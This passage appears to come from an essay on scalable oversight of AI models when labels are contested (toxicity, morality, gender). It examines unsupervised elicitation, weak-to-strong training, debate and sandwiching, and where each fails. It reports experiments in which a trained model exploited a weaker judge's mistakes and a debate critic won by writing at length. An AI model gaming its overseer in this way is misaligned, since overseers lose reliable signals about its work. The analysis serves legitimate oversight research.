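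Some of these errors may be accurate descriptions. Answering "false" to "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" could mean that they should not have this right or that their government denies it to them. Seven of the 38 templates, which produce 1,491 of the 8,094 statements, describe abuses such as "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". For these, "false" is apparently scored as correct even when the group does suffer the abuse. All the models made fewer errors when the statements were about what people *should* have.

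The test also suits ICM unusually well, because the correct label depends only on which right a statement concerns, not on which group. Suppose a base model answers 88% of the statements about each right correctly and its mistakes are scattered among the groups. Changing every answer to the most common one for that right would remove all the errors. ICM does not do exactly this, but it favours regular patterns, so it should have a similar effect. If the most common answer for a right were wrong, ICM would push the labels for all 213 groups towards that wrong answer.

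A model still improves if it stops denying poor people a right that it grants to everyone else, but training on human labels can achieve this too. Delphi, which was trained on human labels, had an error rate of 1.3% on the original statements and 0.2% on those with "should". Delphi is a different model, so the comparison with ICM's 4.1% is rough, but it does not support the idea that human labels are the main obstacle.

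### Moral reasoning or familiar verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have "significant latent moral reasoning abilities" and that methods like ICM are a promising approach to scalable moral alignment. They add that it is still essential for humans to check the results.

Their experiments support part of this. The models had learned from ordinary text how people judge everyday conduct, and ICM could bring that out without human labels. That could save a developer a good deal of money. But a "true" or "false" label contains no reasoning, and a model can reach the same verdict as most people for different reasons.

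*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) directly compares the reasons behind people's and models' moral judgements. Recent versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of judgements. People and models also selected the principles behind each judgement. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. If a person chose honesty and loyalty and a model chose honesty and fairness, the overlap would be about 0.33. For judgements about duties, it was only 0.235.

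Even so, there is a philosophical argument for using coherence in ethics. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* traces Delphi's approach to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. Rawls later argued that philosophers should also use general principles to correct those judgements. This method, called reflective equilibrium, is now standard in moral philosophy. If philosophers justify moral views partly by how well they fit together, searching for labels that fit together seems easier to justify.

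Reflective equilibrium starts from judgements that somebody holds after reflection, and that person can give up a principle when its consequences look monstrous. ICM instead starts from a few random labels and measures fit by how well the model can predict each label from the others. Nobody in the process holds the judgements or has to live with them. Coherence also doesn't pick out a single moral outlook, since a libertarian and a socialist can both be consistent.

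*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' moral judgements align with people's when people largely agree, but don't reflect the range of opinion when people disagree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on dilemmas about allocating kidneys and found that they tended to settle on one recommendation even when people persistently disagreed. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though not always in the cases where people were undecided.

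### Contrast-consistent search

An older method shows how a search for consistency can go wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 to find out what a model "knows" from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The researcher writes each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. CCS then fits a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. It looks for the probe that minimises the following quantity, added up over all questions:

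[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities for the two versions. The first term is zero when they add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from answering 50% every time.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this formula doesn't single out truth. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for questions with the property, and does the reverse for the rest, both terms are zero for every question.

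Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a probe in practice. In one, the probe was supposed to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word every time.

In a more realistic version, each prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. (Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.)

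They expect later methods based on consistency to have similar trouble. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be internally consistent.

Alizadeh and colleagues cite this criticism and argue that ICM overcomes it by also requiring labels to be mutually predictable. That should exclude bananas and sheds, but it is less likely to exclude an ideology, because you can often guess somebody's view on abortion from their views on gun control and taxes.

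### Political leaning instead of truth

Canavan and colleagues tested whether a wider range of methods follow the instructions or the most salient feature. They tested CCS and bootstrapping, an alternative to ICM that uses less compute and reuses a model's own labels as examples. They also tested probes trained on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the probes would work on harder tasks. They did not test ICM itself.

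Their first test used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a professor favoured a randomly chosen answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense changed it by less than two. Distractions that were presumably more salient to the model reduced accuracy more.

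Two further tests used features that occur naturally in the data:

| Dataset | What the prompt asked for | What most methods followed | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR, political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact | Factual correctness | Political leaning | Some combinations of many probes |
| Civil Comments, comments from news sites | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, at least as much | Bootstrapping |

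The methods did well when prompted for political leaning or toxicity instead. In LIAR, the labels for political leaning and truth are uncorrelated, so sorting statements into left and right gives no information about which are true.

Neither exception offers a general solution. The combinations of probes that resisted political leaning on LIAR followed toxicity on Civil Comments, while bootstrapping did the opposite. A developer could not have known in advance which to choose. The researchers could tell what had happened only because they had reference labels for both features. (Those for toxicity come from raters who often disagree, but this doesn't explain why a method would follow them when asked about something else.)

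CCS also sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, so the researcher has to decide. Canavan and colleagues chose the labelling that scored better against the reference labels. If the statements divided left from right and there were no reference labels, the researcher would have to decide which side's statements to label true.

### Arithmetic mixed with politics

A method can also fail by giving a confident answer where it should give none. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political claims. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the political claims as answers to questions and ensure that no answer could be objectively marked right or wrong. One question was how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and one answer called that right a fundamental part of personal liberty.

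Each method gave every answer a truth score. The researchers wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low ones for incorrect solutions and intermediate ones for political claims. They measured this with relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G and P are the scores for maths and politics, Var is the variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) and μ is the average. The result is close to 100% if the maths scores are widely spread and the political scores cluster around the maths average. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

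Three hypothetical methods show why the researchers needed this as well as the AUC. In these examples, half the maths solutions are correct and half the political claims are liberal.

| Scores for correct and incorrect solutions | Scores for liberal and conservative claims | AUC on maths | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 50% |
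| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 1% |

All three rank the maths solutions perfectly. The second scores liberal political statements the way it scores correct arithmetic, and the third mainly detects the subject of the question.

Some methods that Canavan and colleagues tested had AUCs above 0.8 on the maths, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. Even at 60%, if the two averages are equal, the maths scores are only about 1.2 times as widely spread as the political ones.

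Both failures in the table occurred. CCS mostly separated maths from politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct.

A probe trained on the same model with reference labels, and a target of 0.5 for every political claim, gave better scores, roughly those the researchers wanted. Setting those targets required someone to decide first which claims were matters of opinion.

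Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some methods, including those that retrain the model, and did not try every remedy. They also note that the two kinds of question differed so much that some methods could tell them apart by subject, which might not be possible in a real task. A method with low relative confidence may therefore have only separated maths from politics, without favouring a political side. Bootstrapping's preference for liberal answers is harder to explain this way.

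One might also object to the target of 0.5. Some political claims, such as that nobody should be enslaved, seem to deserve a very high score, and philosophers who believe in moral facts would say that many disputed claims are true or false as well. Alizadeh and colleagues in effect take the opposite approach, since in their rights test they count a model as wrong if it does not affirm that refugees should have the right to own property. The two approaches are compatible if a model should be confident about moral claims that nearly everybody accepts after considering them and cautious about those that divide informed people. A developer would then have to determine which claims belong in each group, and couldn't do so from the coherence of a model's labels.

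Researchers could run a fairer version of the test using the disputed Reddit stories that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside. They could mix these with stories from the same forum on which nearly all voters agreed, and calculate relative confidence using the agreed stories instead of the maths. Both groups would have similar subjects and style, so a method could no longer do well or badly just by detecting a change of topic.

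## How the cases differ and what oversight can check in each

To supervise a model on any of these tasks, a developer needs labels that don't come from the model and are better than the supervisor's own guess. The nine cases differ in whether anyone can get such labels:

| Case | Who supplied the label | Can someone get it without relying on the model or the overseer's opinion? | Do people agree on it? | Would more information settle a dispute? |
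|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation from photographs | The people photographed, by stating whom they sought | Yes, by asking them | Mostly, though identity and attraction give different answers | Yes about what they said, no about which definition to use |
| Gender from faces | Researchers, or the people themselves through hashtags | Yes, from the person or an official record | Usually, but these sources can conflict | Not if the parties mean different things by "woman" |
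| Emotion from faces | Search engines, annotators or a vote of test-takers | Only if the person reports the feeling | Two annotators agreed on 61% of AffectNet images | Often, if someone asks the person in time |
| Race, sex and pain from medical images | Patients and their files | Yes | Mostly | Yes about what patients report, no about how much pain justifies surgery |
| Meaning and sentiment of sentences | Hired annotators | Rarely | Often | Sometimes, but an ambiguous sentence needs a convention |
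| Toxic comments | A majority of raters | No, the overseer is one more rater | Two raters disagreed 36% of the time | Only if somebody has misunderstood the comment |
| Everyday social norms | The average of a survey | Yes, from another survey | Ratings varied by about two points on a 0-to-9 scale | Yes about what people accept, no about what they should accept |
| Gender of blog authors | The bloggers | Yes | Nearly always | Yes |
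| Moral and political statements | Crowd workers, Reddit users, fact-checkers or the researchers | For factual claims only | On ETHICS, largely because its makers removed disputed items | For factual claims only |

Researchers have developed several methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't judge well, but they have mostly tested them on tasks like the blog posts, where somebody already had the answers.

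### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model stands in for the human supervisor of a much more capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the "student", on the small model's labels.
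3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do at best.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the result of step 3. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. A student model can beat its supervisor because it has already learned much about the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to show which task is meant. The researchers also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. For the largest difference in model size, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about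 25% to nearly 80%.

Whether that reward is a good idea depends on the kind of label. If the supervisor marks a correct sum as wrong, the student should overrule it. But suppose a forum's moderators want a stricter standard for insults than most websites apply. A student that applies its own standard of toxicity will overrule them too, and the moderators will no longer decide what counts as an insult on their forum.

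Burns and colleagues got their worst results on data about which chatbot answers people preferred, where the PGR was usually about 0.1. A newer experiment suggests that the subjectivity of preferences was not to blame. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, search for better training methods. On public data about chat preferences, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement.

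The agents' search depended on the correct labels. They could not see these labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from the labels. Anthropic acknowledges choosing the problem because it has "a single, objective measure of success". For preferences, a PGR of 1 means that the student predicts the annotators' choices as well as a model trained directly on them, whether or not the annotators preferred the better answers.

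*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a related method, which trains a program to predict when the weak supervisor's label is correct. For a comment that three of five raters call toxic, somebody must decide which answer is correct before the program has anything to predict.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Another approach is to have people label only the cases they can judge reliably and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty. They supplied solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained an evaluator on the easy solutions and used it to help choose among a second model's attempts at all the problems. They expected this to work because checking a solution is easier than finding one.

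Their larger model scored 52.5% on 500 test problems when the evaluator helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each. A plain majority vote among 256 attempts scored at most 46.0%. Current models do far better on such problems, but the comparison shows that an evaluator trained on easy problems can help on a test that includes hard ones.

How far this transfer goes is disputed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model shown third-grade problems did almost as well on college questions as one shown college problems. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are less optimistic. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the past answers of thousands of models, using the formula

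P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the distance grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

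Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little to do with how hard examples were for models. This could explain some of the conflicting results. It is also a problem for overseers, who would pick "easy" examples by what people find easy.

In contested categories, the easy cases are the ones people agree on. Suppose one standard counts a comment as toxic if it insults an individual, and another also counts insults to groups. Both label "You're an idiot" toxic and "Lovely photo" not toxic, but they differ on "All politicians are idiots". A model trained only on the agreed comments still has to label the disputed ones one way or the other, and the developer will not have chosen which. In arithmetic, by contrast, the rules that make 2 + 3 equal 5 also determine the sum of two 50-digit numbers that nobody has added.

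### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison condition where one model argued for a single assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

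The debate figures would fit 92 judges giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 at the end. With so few judges, the 95% margin around the final score of 57.6% is about ten points either way, so that score is not clearly better than guessing. Part of the rise may also come from an unusually low starting score. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

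The researchers chose questions with verifiable answers. They explain that politically polarised topics often lack such answers, so an experiment on them could show that a debate had changed judges' beliefs but not that it had improved their judgement.

A topic can be controversial and still have verifiable answers that don't depend on what people believe. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about it. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Experts labelled the claims after checking them against journal articles. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% overall, and both groups gained about seven points.

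Developers can also use debate to train a model. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When they trained the same model to act as a critic of the solutions as well, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered

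(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the results but not to train the debaters.

In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers imposed a word limit. Because the answers were known, they could tell how often the judge was wrong. In a debate about whether a comment is toxic, it would be much harder to tell whether an argument won because it was good or because it was long. Kenton and colleagues include subjective value judgements among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but their maths results are no evidence that debate works for such judgements.

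The theory of debate also assumes that each question has a correct answer. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the AI's task is to compute a function f that people can't compute themselves, and the judge decides whether the debate proves that y is the answer to question x. Because f is a function, it gives each question exactly one answer. A debate could establish that a comment is toxic according to f, but people would first have to decide which f they want.

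### Experts who mark the result

Researchers can test whether any such method works by "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants do the task with the model's help, and the experts mark the result only at the end.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with exam questions and questions about stories that participants had no time to read in full. They used existing answer keys in place of experts. People who could chat with a model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

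People may have achieved this without learning to spot the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people answered the exam questions correctly less often when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does. In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tested. After researching a model's answers online, participants became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

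The kind of help an AI gives also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checking facts relied too much on an AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's worked better than using either set of ratings alone.

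A sandwiching test needs experts whose answers everyone can accept as correct. If the task is to give moral advice, the result may depend on which ethicist grades the answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) suggests a way to divide the work. Its aim is to build the software a user wants, although the user can't fully describe it or check the finished product. An expert can judge the software by how well it matches the user's intent. Similarly, someone who knows a forum's slang could explain what a coded insult means and leave the moderators to decide whether to allow it.

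### Ruling out wrong answers

An expert who does not know the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama use such exclusions, known as complementary labels, in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. For a question with K options, each in a different specialist's field, they propose asking one randomly chosen specialist whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives the correct label, and a "no" excludes one option.

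A program that is right never picks the excluded option. A program that is wrong picks it with probability 1/(K − 1), because any of the wrong options is equally likely to be the excluded one. If q is the share of the program's answers that avoid the excluded option, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. An exclusion carries less information than a correct label, so at this accuracy researchers need nearly four times as many labels for an equally precise estimate.

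On medical abstracts sorted by disease, the estimate from exclusions was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. The researchers derived the exclusions from known answers, so no specialists took part.

The method could help with a disputed category if people agree on what an item is *not*, but the formula also assumes exactly one right answer. Suppose viewers would accept either "angry" or "disgusted" for a face and reject "happy" and "afraid". A program that picks a rejected word 20% of the time picks the excluded one 10% of the time, so q is 0.9. The formula then gives an accuracy of 70%, although 80% of the program's answers are acceptable.

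If there are only two options, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", excluding one is the same as choosing the other, so the method adds nothing. People with different standards may also exclude each other's answers. In *Tickle v Giggle*, one side ruled out "male" and the other ruled out "female", which leaves no option. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would need new measures of accuracy if human feedback ran out and the boundary of the ground truth became ambiguous. In Tickle's case, the boundary was in dispute even though there was plenty of human feedback.

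### Hidden facts and unchosen standards

A stronger overseer can help when there is a fact to discover. Five annotators couldn't tell which blog post a man had written, but an overseer with better tools might, and the blogger could confirm the answer.

Suppose an overseer knew everything about a comment, including what the writer meant and how every reader felt. She would notice a coded insult that most raters had missed. But if 30% of readers felt insulted and the rest were amused, she couldn't tell from the facts alone whether the comment was toxic, because someone has to decide what percentage is enough.

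Suppose two standards give different yes/no labels to 30% of comments. On each of those comments, a program is right by one standard and wrong by the other. Its two accuracy figures can therefore add up to at most

2 × 70% + 30% = 170%

A program could score 100% by one standard and 70% by the other, or 85% by both. Better oversight can remove its mistakes on the comments where the standards agree. Once those mistakes are gone, raising its score by one standard lowers its score by the other by the same amount.

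Whoever chooses between the standards needs authority, meaning that the people affected have reason to accept the decision because of who made it and how. A forum's owner has some authority over what people may post there, and a parliament has authority over what a legal term means. An Australian judge and the UK Supreme Court have read "sex" differently in their countries' discrimination laws, and a more accurate face classifier would not have helped either of them decide what the word means in those laws.

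The choice need not be arbitrary, because evidence about who leaves a forum under each rule and arguments about fairness can inform it. Once the owner has chosen a rule, there may again be a hidden fact about whether a particular comment breaks it, and the oversight methods become useful.

### When overseers cannot tell which it is

An overseer may not know whether a dispute is about a fact or a standard. The overseer can't tell from the disagreement alone, because people disagree about facts, such as whether masks work, and about standards, such as what counts as polite. Philosophers who believe in moral facts think a moral question may also have a correct answer that people don't know.

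One useful test is to replace the disputed word with each side's definition. Raters who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may all agree that it insults a group but no individual, in which case they disagree about the standard. If they still disagree after the replacement, for example because some think the writer was joking, they should look for evidence. It also helps to ask both sides what would change their minds.

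An overseer could also give both sides the same evidence and see whether they converge, as the two groups in the COVID-19 experiment partly did. But people can converge on a mistake. Carro and colleagues had some judges deliberate in panels. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

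Some cases will remain unclear, and many questions mix facts with standards. Whether a knee replacement would relieve a patient's pain is a factual question, but whether the relief justifies the risk of surgery also depends on a standard. The objection is right that nobody can sort every question in advance, but it does not follow that a stronger overseer could settle them all. Even if there are moral facts and she could find them, researchers would have no answer key to confirm that she had, so people would still have to decide whether to accept her judgement.

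Confusing standards with facts can do harm in either direction. A developer who mistakes a standard for a fact will discard dissenting ratings as noise. A developer who treats a factual question, such as whether a vaccine is safe, as a matter of standards may let a poll decide it. Recording which definition each rater used makes both mistakes easier to correct.

### Four ways to handle an unsettled label

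If nobody has settled on a standard, developers have several options:

| Remedy | What an overseer can check | What remains to be decided | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name whose judgement counts | Whether the program predicts that group's labels | Who chooses the group | Toxic comments |
| Report a spread of answers | Whether the predicted shares match people's answers | What to do about each item | Social norms, ambiguous sentences |
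| Abstain | Whether the program answers only where a standard exists | Who handles the other items | Moral and political statements |
| Leave the label to the person concerned | Whether the program records that person's answer | What to do if the person doesn't answer | Gender, orientation, race, feelings and pain |

Choosing a group whose judgement counts, as in jury learning, is the only one of these remedies that gives a definite answer for every comment, so it suits a forum that has to either remove a comment or leave it up. But the program's answers have no more authority than the people who chose the group.

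Reporting the spread of people's answers discards less information than reporting a single label. An overseer can check the predicted spread by collecting the comments that the program predicts 30% of people will call "toxic" and seeing whether about 30% do. The percentage is enough for a researcher who studies opinion, but a moderator still needs a rule for turning it into a decision.

Even abstaining, which seems the most modest option, has consequences. If a moderation program gives no answer on a comment and nobody else looks at it, the comment stays up. Abstaining can also inflate a program's accuracy. If raters are unanimous on 60 of 100 comments, a program that answers only those 60 may score 100%, so developers should report how many items it skipped. The program also has to recognise which items to skip, and the unsupervised methods that gave confident scores to political opinions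 did this badly.

When the person concerned decides the label, a classifier is often unnecessary, because you can ask them in a form or a conversation. This works less well when a label concerns several people, such as the writer and the target of a toxic comment. It also doesn't work for researchers studying hiring discrimination, who need to know what gender recruiters perceived. And some people have good reason not to answer, such as a gay man in a country where he could go to prison for being gay. His entry should stay blank, because filling it with a classifier's guess would override his decision and could put him in danger.
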